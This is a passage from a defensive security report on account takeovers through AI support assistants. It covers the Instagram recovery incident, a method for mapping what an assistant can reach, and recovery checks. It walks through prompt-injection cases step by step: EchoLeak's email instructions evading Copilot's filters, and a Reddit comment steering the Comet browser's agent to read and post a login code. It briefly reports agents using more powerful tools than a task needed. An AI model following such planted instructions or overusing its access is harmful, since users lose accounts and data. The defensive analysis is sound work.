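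"Separate" may overstate the distinction, though. In the same letter, Meta wrote that disabling the AI-assisted tool removed the vulnerable code path from production (the live system that customers use). If so, the faulty code was part of the product even if it was separate from the model. The distinction would matter little to a user who lost an account, or to a manager deciding whether to launch, who has to approve the assistant and the code behind it together.

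Meta's letter and the hackers' video also differ on what the assistant did. In the letter, the system sends a reset link to an address that is not on the account. In the video, the attacker asks the assistant to link a new address to the account and then receives a code. At the retailer, these would be failures of different tools:

- **The reset tool sends the link to whatever address the model supplies.** The attacker needs only this tool. Code that compares the address with the customer record would stop the attack.
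- **The assistant first uses its tool for changing the contact email.** The attacker's address is now in the customer record, so the comparison succeeds and the reset goes through. To stop this attack, the retailer would have to control who can change the address.

In the notation above, the system fails to check that $e \in F(a)$ in one case, and the attacker makes the condition true in the other. Meta promised to verify addresses against existing account information before any reset. That would fix the fault Meta described, but it would not be enough if the assistant could also add an address to the account beforehand. The video doesn't prove that it could. The attacker asked the assistant to link the address to the account, but the assistant may only have passed the address to the function that sends codes.

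Critics blamed the decision to give a chatbot this power at all. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls" (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, advised companies not to connect a support bot in a way that allows "one-shot account takeovers".

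Both men commented before Meta wrote its letter of 5 June, so they relied on the video and news reports. Their argument is still fairly convincing in light of the letter. It explains why one missing check did so much harm, since nobody would have lost an account if the same bug had been behind an assistant that could only answer questions. Westnedge's diagnosis is also closer to Meta's than it sounds, because checking whether an address belongs to an account is a form of access control. The two sides differ mainly over whether the missing check was a coding mistake or a sign that Meta had granted the access too freely, though it could easily have been both.

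Experts who spoke to Reuters classed the attack as prompt injection, but Willison thought it hardly qualified. The attacker in the video asked for help with an account, which Meta had built the assistant to provide, and lied about whose account it was. The attacker didn't ask the assistant to disregard any instruction from Meta.

This evidence supports Willison's argument. The prompt-injection label would fit better if Meta had instructed the model never to send codes to an unlisted address and the attacker had got it to break that rule, but neither Meta's letter nor Stone's statement discloses the model's instructions. The label matters because it suggests a remedy. A company that thinks it has a prompt-injection problem may spend months training the model to resist manipulation, while a stranger could still get a reset link just by asking for one.

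"Confused deputy" is a better but imperfect description, because the system had already failed at authentication by accepting a stranger as the account holder.

Schneier (2026), a security technologist, expected that Meta had blocked this particular tactic, but argued in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* that there are many others and that nobody can block them as a class. He concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job.

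Schneier's objection is strong against any defence that depends on the model recognising a liar, but weaker against the repair that Meta promised. Ordinary code that refuses to send a reset to an address not on file blocks a whole class of attacks, however the request is worded. But some honest users need an exception. Sara Isgur, whose hacker had replaced her email address, could not have recovered her account under that rule. If a company lets the chatbot decide who deserves an exception, Schneier's objection applies in full, so the company needs another way to check identity.

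Meta's letter and the press reports leave out several facts that would help settle the dispute. Meta has not explained in either whether the address check was absent from the start or broke later. A code change in mid-April would fit the official start date, but the Telegram discussions in March, if they were about the same flaw, suggest that it was older. It is also unclear whether the assistant assessed ownership at all or simply carried out each request, and whether Instagram's other recovery routes used the same code. Whether testing before launch would have found the flaw depends partly on these answers.

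### What Meta did afterwards

Meta wrote that on 31 May it disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code had produced. It then put every account that might have been affected behind a security checkpoint that required users to authenticate again. Whittaker noted some reports that hacks were continuing several days later. These reports could have come from people who had only just discovered an earlier takeover, or the flaw could have persisted after the announcement that Meta had fixed it.

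Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee whose account was taken over, told Reuters that she got it back in about five to ten minutes. Other victims could not recover their accounts through the same AI assistant the attackers had used, and had no option to speak to a human, according to MacRumors.

Meta told the states that it was "unaware of what, if any, personal information was accessed". Someone in control of an account could have read its private messages and seen the owner's contact details and date of birth. Linked services may also have been exposed, and access to one account can give an attacker access to others, as it did in Honan's case. According to Meta's entry in Maine's list, the company notified users on 19 June, 19 days after the discovery, and did not offer identity-theft protection. ClaimDepot reports that Meta also notified the attorneys general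 of California and Vermont.

Reuters linked a one-day fall of more than 5% in Meta's share price to the takeovers, but added that shareholders were already worried about the company's spending on AI. The fall alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Accounts of how Meta handled the assistant appear to conflict. Meta told the attorneys general that it had disabled "the AI-assisted support tool" and would repair the address check before relaunching it. Whittaker took this to mean that Meta had switched off the chatbot. But the internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe record an agreement "to leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, IG Forgot Password Chat, while keeping all other entry points available.

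Both statements can be true if Meta was using different names for different parts of the same service. The letter calls the disabled tool High Touch Support and describes it as help for people locked out of Instagram. This resembles an experiment with a "forgot password" chat, and it fits the March announcement, in which login help was a limited trial alongside the general assistant for people already logged in. On this reading, Meta disabled the part that the attackers had used and left the rest of the assistant running. However, neither the letter nor Isaac and Tan's report confirms that High Touch Support and the "forgot password" chat are the same thing. If they aren't, the letter gave the states a more reassuring account than the internal decision supports.

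Even the favourable reading leaves open whether the other entry points were safe. According to the letter of 5 June, Meta was still reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms for the same kind of fault. If it decided to leave the other products on before finishing that review, it took the risk that one of them shared the bug. It may have had good reason to think none did, such as a quick check of the code behind each one, but Isaac and Tan quote no passage that gives one. One employee wrote to colleagues that "security testing is a continuous process."

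The takeovers did not slow Meta's wider plans for AI assistants much. In early June, it introduced an assistant that businesses can use to serve customers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, for tasks such as booking appointments and completing transactions. Two months later, Lieberman (2026) announced in *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* that an AI assistant had become the primary source of support for outside programmers who build on Meta's platforms. Its help includes setting up accounts and configuring permissions.

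## Listing what the assistant can do and who can steer it

Before launch, a company can do much of the checking that Meta was still doing after shutting down its faulty recovery tool. The company needs to list everything the assistant can use, identify the actions that could let someone take over an account, and work out who could make the assistant take those actions.

### What goes on the list

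The assistant's settings include a list of tools, but the assistant can often reach more than the list suggests. Goel models an assistant as

$$A = (M, T, E, P)$$

where $M$ is the language model, $T$ the set of tools, $E$ the environment in which the tools run, and $P$ the authority available to the assistant.

Tools tend to inherit access from the environment they run in. Suppose an engineer has stored the password for the retailer's cloud storage on the server where the tools run. Any tool that can run commands on that server can use the password, although no tool description mentions it. When Goel tested a similar arrangement, the agent accessed the stored secrets in all ten runs. A tool that fails can also print a key in an error log, so any log the assistant can read belongs on the list too.

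For each access token, the retailer should record what it permits, who holds a copy and when it expires. An engineer should look up the permissions at the service that accepts the token rather than rely on the tool's description, because the token may permit a lot more than the developers meant the tool to do.

For each data source, who can write to it matters as much as who can read it, because anything a language model reads may contain instructions.

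Suppose the retailer draws up its list and finds the following. One token covers all six tools and works on every customer's account. The assistant answers both logged-in customers and visitors who say they are locked out. When it opens an order, it also reads the notes that customers and couriers have added. An outside supplier runs the chat window and keeps a copy of the token. A support manager can edit the assistant's standing instructions. Customers log in with only a password, and the website's "forgot password" page sends a reset link to the contact email on file.

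### Working backwards from a takeover

Judging each tool separately can miss risks that arise when tools are combined. Changing the contact email looks routine because customers change email providers all the time. Sending a reset link looks even safer because the link goes only to the address on file, whoever asked for it. But if the assistant changes the email and then sends the link, whoever supplied the new address can take over the account.

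Goel treats such combinations, in which no single tool call is unsafe, as a separate category of risk. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to AI agents, also describes chains of actions that look harmless individually.

Checking every combination of tools becomes impractical as the number of tools grows. Order matters because a reset link sent before the address changes goes to the rightful owner. Six tools give 30 ordered pairs and 120 ordered triples, which a patient reviewer could check, but 60 tools give 3,540 pairs and 205,320 triples.

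It is easier to start from the takeover and ask what would bring it about. At the retailer, an intruder can get into an account by this rule:

$$X \Leftarrow C \wedge R$$

Here $C$ means that the intruder can read mail sent to the contact address on file, and $R$ means that the retailer sends a reset link to that address. The reviewer then looks for everything that could make each condition true. The assistant's tool for changing the contact email can make $C$ true. Its reset tool can make $R$ true, but so can the "forgot password" page, which anyone can use.

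Taking the reset tool away from the assistant would not have prevented takeovers at this retailer. An intruder who had got the contact email changed could still request a reset link from the website, so changing the email is enough to take over the account. A reviewer who listed only the assistant's tools would have missed this.

The tool for messaging a customer can also lead to a takeover, but only if the customer is tricked into helping. An intruder who can influence the message through the chat can trigger a password reset, then have the assistant ask the customer to reply with the reset link or paste it into a web page. The message would come from the retailer's real address, so even a careful customer might trust it.

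The two read-only tools, which look up an account and read its orders, reveal a name, a delivery address and recent purchases. Mat Honan's attackers got into his Apple account with details that Amazon had shown them. If the retailer's own phone desk accepts a recent order as proof of identity, an intruder could get the order details from the assistant and use them to pass that check. The retailer can find out what its own phone desk accepts, but it can't know what every other company does.

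Refunds can make a takeover profitable, particularly if the assistant can pay to a card other than the one the customer used, but they don't give anyone control of an account.

### One mailbox, many accounts

An assistant that reads staff mail needs a longer list, because its reach depends on accounts that appear nowhere in its settings. Let $B$ be the set of mailboxes the assistant can read, and let $r(a)$ be the mailbox that receives reset messages for account $a$. If a reset message is enough to get into an account, then the assistant's access to mail exposes

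$$\{a : r(a) \in B\}$$

or, in words, every account whose reset messages arrive in a mailbox the assistant can read.

Besides the shop page, the retailer's buyer may have used her work address for several suppliers' ordering sites and a courier. If she had 20 such accounts, about 18 would be exposed at the rate Wang and colleagues found among major websites with single-factor login. Suppliers' sites may be stricter or laxer than the popular ones in that sample, so the retailer would have to check them. Searching the mailbox for old welcome and reset messages would find many of the accounts.

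If one of the exposed accounts is itself a mailbox, an intruder who resets its password can also receive the reset messages sent there. The reviewer should therefore add that mailbox to $B$ and repeat the exercise until nothing new turns up. Honan's attackers moved from one account to the next in a similar way.

To take over an account through an assistant that can read the mailbox, someone has to request a password reset, which is easy on most sites because the "forgot password" page is public. The assistant then has to open the message before the link expires, and the link has to reach the attacker. Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads email nearly always has the first two, because the mailbox is private and strangers can write to it. It can be hard to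 tell whether the assistant also has a way to send data out.

### Who can steer it

The Instagram attackers steered Meta's assistant by asking it for what they wanted. Attackers can also hide instructions in text that an assistant reads, pose as a trusted user, or steal the credentials of the assistant or its users.

| Case | Way in | Attack or demonstration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot), 2025 | Instructions in an email | Demonstration | Exposed data; no takeover |
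| Comet browser, 2025 | Instructions in a Reddit comment | Demonstration | Takeover of a user's Perplexity account |
| BodySnatcher (ServiceNow), 2025 | An administrator's email address and a shared secret | Demonstration | Takeover with full administrator powers |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stolen access tokens | Attack | Stolen company data; no takeover in Google's account of it |
| Binance, October 2026 | An engineer's hijacked computer and an internal AI tool | Attack | Takeover of staff systems; theft of $6.3 billion |

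The demonstrations show only what was possible when the researchers carried them out, not how often attackers try the same thing or how the current versions of these products would behave.

### Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, can read the emails and files that the employee using it can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to make it leak those emails and files by sending the employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' disclosure.

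The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary request to the recipient, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it searched the mailbox for relevant material, found the attacker's email along with company documents, and followed the instructions. It put confidential details into the web address of an image and included the image in its answer. The chat window automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

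Microsoft had anticipated parts of this attack. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The chat window loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web pages on request, so the attacker could route the image through it. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

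Copilot had no tool for sending email, but private data it read could still reach an outsider because the chat window loaded images in its answers. A reviewer who relied on the tool list could reasonably have missed this, since loading images isn't normally considered a tool. The retailer should therefore list everything that happens to the assistant's answers, including whether a program opens links in them to show a preview.

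Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack. That finding depends on what Microsoft and the researchers could observe themselves, because an employee would have had little reason to report a broken image.

EchoLeak exposed data but did not take over any accounts. In principle, it could have leaked a password reset link from the mailbox. But the attacker would have had to request the reset, and the attack would have worked only if the employee used Copilot and Copilot retrieved that message before the link expired.

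An assistant that can act as well as read removes this timing problem. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can open pages and use the sites where its user is logged in. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a July 2025 demonstration in which a user opened a Reddit discussion and asked Comet to summarise it. One comment contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag.

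After the user clicked once to ask for the summary, Comet followed the instructions. It copied the email address from the user's Perplexity account page and started a new login with it, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. It read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted the address and code as a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker could then use them to log in to the user's account.

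Each site worked as it should have. Perplexity sent the code to the right inbox, and Gmail showed that inbox to a browser where its owner was logged in. Browsers have long had rules that stop one site from reading another, but those rules don't help when the browser's own assistant reads and copies the information on the user's behalf.

Chaikin and Sahib had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw, because their employer, Brave, makes a rival browser and was developing a similar assistant. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days, which leaves little doubt that it was real. Brave found Perplexity's first repair incomplete and judged a later one sufficient on 13 August. It published its findings a week later, then discovered that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

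A company's list should also include assistants it never set up, such as the one in the Comet browser. If the retailer's buyer installs such a browser at work, its assistant can use every site where she is logged in, including her work mailbox and the shop page, even if the retailer never gave it a token.

### A false identity

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to run IT support and other internal services. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that a stranger could pose as any user and operate the software's AI agents. Costello named the flaw BodySnatcher, and it is CVE-2025-12420 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

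The agent in the demonstration could create records in any table of a customer's system, including the tables that define users and their roles. ServiceNow supplied the agent as an example to every customer that installed the AI application.

1. Outside programs connected to ServiceNow's agents with a secret that was the same for every customer. Anyone who learned it could connect to any customer that had these connections switched on.
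2. To decide whose account a request came from, the connection asked only for an email address. Costello supplied an administrator's address, and the system treated the request as the administrator's, without a password or a second factor.
3. Costello instructed the agent to create a new user and make that user an administrator.
4. The agent asked for confirmation before each of the two changes. Its questions went to an address that an attacker couldn't read, but Costello only had to wait about ten seconds and send an approval.
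5. Costello set a password for the new account through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

The confirmation in step 4 helps when a model has misinterpreted a user's request, but it's useless against an impostor because the confirmation prompt goes to whoever made the request. Companies often count such a step as human approval, so the permission list should record who gives the approval and how the system verifies that person's identity.

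Before finding a route to the agent, Costello could do little more with the false identity than message a company's human support staff under an administrator's name and hope that someone acted on it. With the agent, the same flaw gave a stranger full control of the system. This is better evidence than the Instagram case that giving an assistant broad powers makes existing flaws worse, because AppOmni describes what the flaw allowed both with and without the agent.

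The agent could also run outside testing without being deployed to a chat channel, as long as its status was "active" and the user had the right permissions. Before Costello's work, the general understanding was that agents had to be deployed first. A company that listed only the assistants its staff talked to would have left this one out. ServiceNow's management software marks agents that nobody has used for 90 days, which gives its customers an easy place to start looking.

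ServiceNow changed the secret and removed the agent within a week of the report. Its advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), confirms that a stranger could "impersonate another user" and do whatever that user was allowed to do. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January, more than ten weeks after the repair. ServiceNow had emailed its customers in October, but those that run the software on their own servers had to install the update themselves.

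AppOmni, which sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. Its commercial interest is a reason for some scepticism about the ranking, but the demonstration doesn't depend on the ranking.

### Stolen credentials and hijacked tools

An attacker who has the assistant's token doesn't need to persuade the assistant of anything. Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. It held a token for each connection that businesses had set up between it and Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen copies of these tokens in August 2025 to export large amounts of data from Salesforce.

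The thefts ran from about 8 to 18 August. The attackers copied records of users, accounts, sales and support cases, then searched them for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Google, whose investigators wrote the report, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

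This was a real attack, and it directly exposed data. Google's investigators thought the attackers mainly wanted to collect credentials. Those could have led to takeovers elsewhere, but the investigators don't report any.

The response to the Drift breach shows how a good list helps a company act quickly. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google now advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. A company that had a list of the tokens it had given Drift could cancel them that afternoon without having to find them first.

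Because permissions were narrow, the attackers could read only mailboxes that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company. By contrast, if someone stole the chat supplier's copy of the retail assistant's token, they could use all six tools on every customer's account.

The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is the most recent of these cases and by far the most expensive. An AI tool played a smaller part in it than some headlines suggested. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the timeline from Binance's incident report.

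In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets (the systems that hold its cryptocurrency) downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September, they posed as a company that didn't exist and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, they gave the engineer a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers from the wallets.

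The attackers emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and then moved on to others. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, put the loss at about $6.3 billion and reported no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers didn't need the keys if they could get the service to approve transfers for them, which would be Hardy's confused deputy problem on a much larger scale. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

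The AI tool helped the attackers take over staff systems, and they then used stolen credentials to move the money. Constantin's timeline omits what the tool was allowed to do and whether the attackers gave it instructions or only used its connections. Nobody outside the investigation can judge without those details whether the attackers would have succeeded as easily if they hadn't had the tool.

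In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element. Segal says the other steps were familiar, including reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. That seems right on the published facts. The tool's role still belongs on any company's list, because anyone who had broken into an authorized employee's computer could steer it. A company might describe such a tool as "internal only" and not consider outsiders further.

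*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials.

### Mistakes without an attacker

An assistant can also misuse its access without anyone trying to make it do so. Meta had such an incident, reported in March 2026, with an AI agent it used internally. Goel tested a simple version in which the agent only needed to read and write files for its task, but also had a tool for running any command on the computer. It used the more powerful tool in four of the ten runs. The test was small, but it shows that an agent may use a permission merely because it has it.

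At the retailer, a mistake could give an honest customer access to someone else's account. Suppose two customers have the same name, and one of them asks the assistant to update her contact email. If the assistant looks up the name and picks the wrong record, the other customer's reset links will go to the customer who made the request. She may never notice, but she could open the account whenever she liked, and its owner could no longer recover it by email.

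The assistant makes so many changes that even a low error rate would lead it to change the wrong account from time to time. If it chose the wrong record once in 10,000 changes and made 500 changes a day, this would happen every 20 days on average. For customers who have logged in, the application can prevent the error by supplying the account number itself. For visitors who say they are locked out, the model has to find the account from what they tell it, so the risk remains.

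### The retailer's permission map

The retailer can fit this map on one page, with a row for each tool, token and data source. "Anyone in the chat" covers both logged-in customers and visitors who claim to be locked out, because the single token lets the assistant open any account for either. Order notes get their own row because the people who write them could steer any tool the assistant can use after reading a note.

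Every "yes" in the last column needs either a check on who is asking or a limit on what the assistant may do. The retailer should start with the change of contact email, because that alone gives away an account. It should also review the map whenever it adds a tool. A seventh tool would add 12 ordered pairs to the existing 30, and even a tool that is harmless by itself could make possible a takeover that the first six couldn't complete.

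| Tool, token or data source | What it reaches | Who could steer or misuse it | Could it give away an account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an account | Any customer's name, address and contact details | Anyone in the chat | Yes, if a support desk accepts the details as proof of identity |
| Read orders | Any customer's purchases and order notes | Anyone in the chat | Yes, if a support desk accepts a recent order as proof of identity |
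| Message the contact on file | Any customer's inbox, from the retailer's real address | Anyone in the chat | Yes, if the message tricks the customer into passing on a reset link |
| Change the contact email | The address that receives reset links | Anyone in the chat; nobody, if the model picks the wrong record | Yes, by itself, because the "forgot password" page is public |
| Send a password-reset link | The contact email on file | Anyone in the chat | Yes, after a change of contact email |
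| Issue a refund | The retailer's money | Anyone in the chat | No, but it can make a takeover profitable |
| Order notes | Everything the model does after reading them | Customers and couriers | Yes, through hidden instructions |
| Access token | All six tools, on every account | The retailer's engineers, the chat supplier and anyone who steals a copy | Yes, without using the chat |
| Standing instructions | The assistant's behaviour in every chat | The support manager and anyone who takes over the manager's login | Yes, on many accounts at once |
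| Server and logs | Any passwords or keys stored there | Anyone who can steer a tool that reads them | Yes, if they include a key to customer records |
| Links and images in the assistant's answers | Outside websites | Anyone whose text the model reads | Yes, if they leak a reset link or code |
| "Forgot password" page (outside the assistant) | The contact email on file | Any visitor to the website | Yes, after a change of contact email |
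| Staff mailbox (if the retailer connects one) | Every account whose reset messages arrive there | Anyone who can send the employee an email | Yes, if the assistant can pass on what it reads |

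## Checking identity before an account is changed

Changing the contact email is the most dangerous action on the retailer's map, but honest customers sometimes need to do it, for instance when they leave the employer whose email address they signed up with. The retailer has to allow the change without accepting anything typed in the chat as proof of identity.

One way to do this is to restrict what the deciding program may look at:

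$$D = f(a, e, V)$$

Here $D$ is the decision to allow or refuse, $a$ the account, $e$ the requested address and $V$ the set of proofs that the login system has checked for this person. The conversation isn't an input, so a stranger can pick any $a$ and $e$ and tell the assistant any story without adding to $V$. This works only if customers enter their codes on a page that sends the codes directly to the login system. If the program relies on the model's report that a customer entered the right code, anyone who can mislead the model can add a proof.

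### What the NIST standard accepts

*Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) points out that recovery puts the whole account at risk when it is weaker than login. NIST's login standard therefore bases the proof needed for recovery on the strength of the login. The standard is mandatory for US federal agencies and optional for a retailer.

Temoshok and colleagues recognise four account recovery methods. A saved recovery code is a long random code that the account holder prints or writes down in advance. An issued code goes to a recovery address when the holder needs it. It can be as short as six digits because it expires after 10 minutes if sent by text message, 24 hours by email, or 21 days by post within the contiguous United States. A recovery contact is a trusted person who receives the code for the holder. The fourth method repeats the identity check the company made at enrolment,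 such as comparing a face with a passport.

| Strongest login the account supports | Proof required for recovery |
|---|---|
| Level 1: one factor, such as a password | One code: saved, issued or sent to a recovery contact |
| Level 2: two factors | Two codes obtained by different methods; or one code plus a login factor that still works; or a repeat of the identity check |
| Level 3: two factors, including a cryptographic key that can't leave its device | As for level 2 if the company has checked the holder's identity; after an in-person check at the highest level, a match with the biometric sample taken then |

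The retailer's password-only accounts are at level 1, so one code sent to the email on file is enough to recover them. The standard also lets a company add its own recovery method, such as contacting a support agent, if it bases the method on a risk analysis and documents it. Recovery through an AI assistant could qualify, and anyone reviewing such an assistant can ask to see the analysis.

Under the standard, issued codes go to "a claimant-chosen address", meaning that the claimant chooses among the recovery addresses already on the account, each of which the holder has confirmed with a code. Out of context, the phrase is easy to misread as describing the Instagram fault.

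After every recovery, the company must notify the account holder and explain how to dispute it. NIST requires companies to support at least two notification addresses per account and to send the notice to all of them, though they can usually skip postal addresses. A letter is required if the only other address is the one that received the recovery code. An account with only an email and a delivery address would therefore need a letter after every emailed recovery, and the retailer would probably find it cheaper to ask customers for a phone number.

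The standard lists recovery and the addition of a login factor as examples of events that need a notice. A change of contact email should also trigger one. If an intruder requests the change and the program updates the record before notifying "the contact on file", the notice goes to the intruder.

### A check in the back-end program

The following pseudocode is stricter than the NIST minimum for a password-only account, because every later reset depends on the contact email. The time limits are illustrative.

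```
SEND_RESET(account, address)
  if address is not on file for account: REFUSE
  if account has already had 3 resets today: REFUSE
  send a single-use link to address
  notify every other contact on file

CHANGE_CONTACT(account, new_address)
  proofs = what the login system has verified for this person
  ignore any code sent to new_address
  ignore a password that someone reset in the last 7 days
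  if fewer than 2 different kinds of proof remain: REFUSE
  old_contacts = every contact now on file
  send a code to new_address; if nobody enters it: REFUSE
  notify old_contacts, with a link to object
  wait 72 hours
  if anyone objected: HOLD for a trained person to review
  save new_address
  notify old_contacts and new_address
  for 30 days, let old_contacts freeze the account
```

A customer who logs in with her password and enters a code sent to her old email has given two kinds of proof. If she has lost access to that inbox, she could use the password and either a code texted to a phone on file or a saved recovery code. A code sent to the new address only catches typing errors.

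The seven-day rule deals with proofs of identity that only appear independent. An intruder in the customer's inbox can reset her password, log in with it, and then enter an emailed code. The password and the code count as two kinds of proof, but the intruder got both through the inbox. Ignoring the new password stops the intruder from replacing the contact email straight away and keeping control after the customer gets her inbox back. It doesn't keep them out of the account, since they have already logged in with only the password.

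An objection leads to a review, because the person objecting could be the thief. If someone steals a customer's inbox and she tries to move her account to a new address, the thief will see the notice and could object. The freeze likewise gives neither side access until a reviewer has checked the evidence. It would also have helped someone like Sara Isgur, whose contact details a hacker had replaced, if she had read the notice within 30 days.

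The Instagram request, as Meta described it, would fail at the first line of `SEND_RESET` because the attacker's address wasn't on file. If the assistant had first tried to link that address to the account, as the hackers' video may show, `CHANGE_CONTACT` would have blocked the change, because the attacker's only proof was a code sent to the new address, and the check doesn't count that as proof. The VPN wouldn't have helped the attacker, because neither function uses location as proof.

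An attacker with two valid proofs of identity, perhaps a stolen recovery code and a hijacked phone number, would get as far as the 72-hour wait. The owner could then object, but only if she reads the notice. Perhaps nobody was reading mail for the dormant Obama White House account. The retailer could hold every contact change for review on accounts that have been idle for years.

All of this has to be in the back-end program so that the "forgot password" page, the phone desk and staff tools use the same two functions. The assistant also needs narrower permissions so that it can't write to the contact field directly.

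### What defeats each proof

| Choice | What defeats it | Whom it locks out |
|---|---|---|
| Contact already on file | A stolen inbox or phone number; an earlier fraudulent change | People who have changed jobs, universities or phone numbers |
| Passkey | A stolen device that the thief can unlock; a weaker recovery route around it | People who lost their only device, or never set up a passkey |
| Saved recovery code | Phishing; theft of the paper or file | People who lost the code or never saved one |
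| Identity document | Forged or stolen documents | People without accepted documents; accounts with no verified name |
| Video selfie | Face-swap software feeding a false camera | People without a camera or an enrolled video; genuine users whom the software misjudges |
| Location signal | A VPN or a rented home internet connection | Travellers and people who have moved, if the company requires a match |
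| Waiting period | An owner who doesn't read the notice | Nobody permanently, but everyone has to wait |

The best large comparison of such proofs of identity is *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), which examined over 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts, mostly from 2018. A prompt on the owner's phone stopped 99% of attacks that began with phishing and 90% of targeted attacks. Texted codes stopped 96% and 76%, respectively. Questions about what the owner knew stopped as few as 10% of the phishing attacks. Attackers' tools have improved since, so the exact rates will be out of date, but a proof tied to a device should still be more secure than one a person can be tricked into revealing.

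### Forged selfies and documents

Selfie checks appeal to companies because users can still take a selfie when they have lost every other way to prove their identity. Meta added an optional selfie video to its recovery process in 2025. The Decoder, citing the website The CyberSec Guru, reports that some of the Instagram attackers passed an automated identity check with AI-generated clips made from the victim's public photos. Meta's letter to the states doesn't mention this, so the claim rests on one outlet, but it is plausible. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites earlier research in which an animated face made from a single photograph could pass liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera.

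*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) examined companies that check visitors' ages for adult websites, ten of which estimate age from a selfie. The researchers ran each of these ten services on a simulated phone and replaced the camera feed with their own images or video. This fooled nine of them, and the tenth accepted a false feed from a modified real phone. Ordinary face filters, such as an ageing effect, fooled nine of the ten. Some services asked for a head turn or a change of expression, but each always asked for the same movements, so an attacker could prepare a video in advance.

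Account recovery could be harder to fool than those services, which judge age and mostly don't compare the face with a particular person's. Randomised instructions also help. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), six volunteers performed random gestures, either as themselves or behind a live face swap. The system accepted two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, either rate could easily be several percentage points off.

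Some gestures may help the attacker. When people covered part of their face with a hand, face swaps from one of the two tools were harder to detect than when they sat still. That tool was running with a feature that keeps hands and other objects in front of the false face, which may explain the result, although the researchers didn't test it with the feature off. A gesture that exposes fakes now may also stop working as the tools change.

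Liveness detection products varied widely in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 tests. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of 12 systems that needed no action from the user met the department's threshold for catching attacks. That system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. The tests covered fakes presented to a camera, such as masks or screens, so a good score doesn't show whether a product would catch a false video feed that bypasses the camera.

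Document checks did worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of seven systems accepted too many fraudulent documents. One system rejected over 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of the fakes. In the age-check study, four of eight services accepted documents that the researchers had made obviously fake, but the two that also compared the portrait with a selfie did not accept them.

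*Introducing selfie for sign-in* (Gronberg and Forszt, 2026) announced Google's selfie recovery in July. The user must record a reference video in advance and, according to Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video*, can't add one while locked out. Without that rule, a stranger could enrol their own face during recovery and then match it, much as the Instagram attackers confirmed their own email address. Google doesn't currently offer selfie recovery to members of its Advanced Protection Program, which is meant for people at high risk of attack. It gives no reason, but the exclusion would make sense if Google considers a face too weak a proof of identity for them.

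### Location

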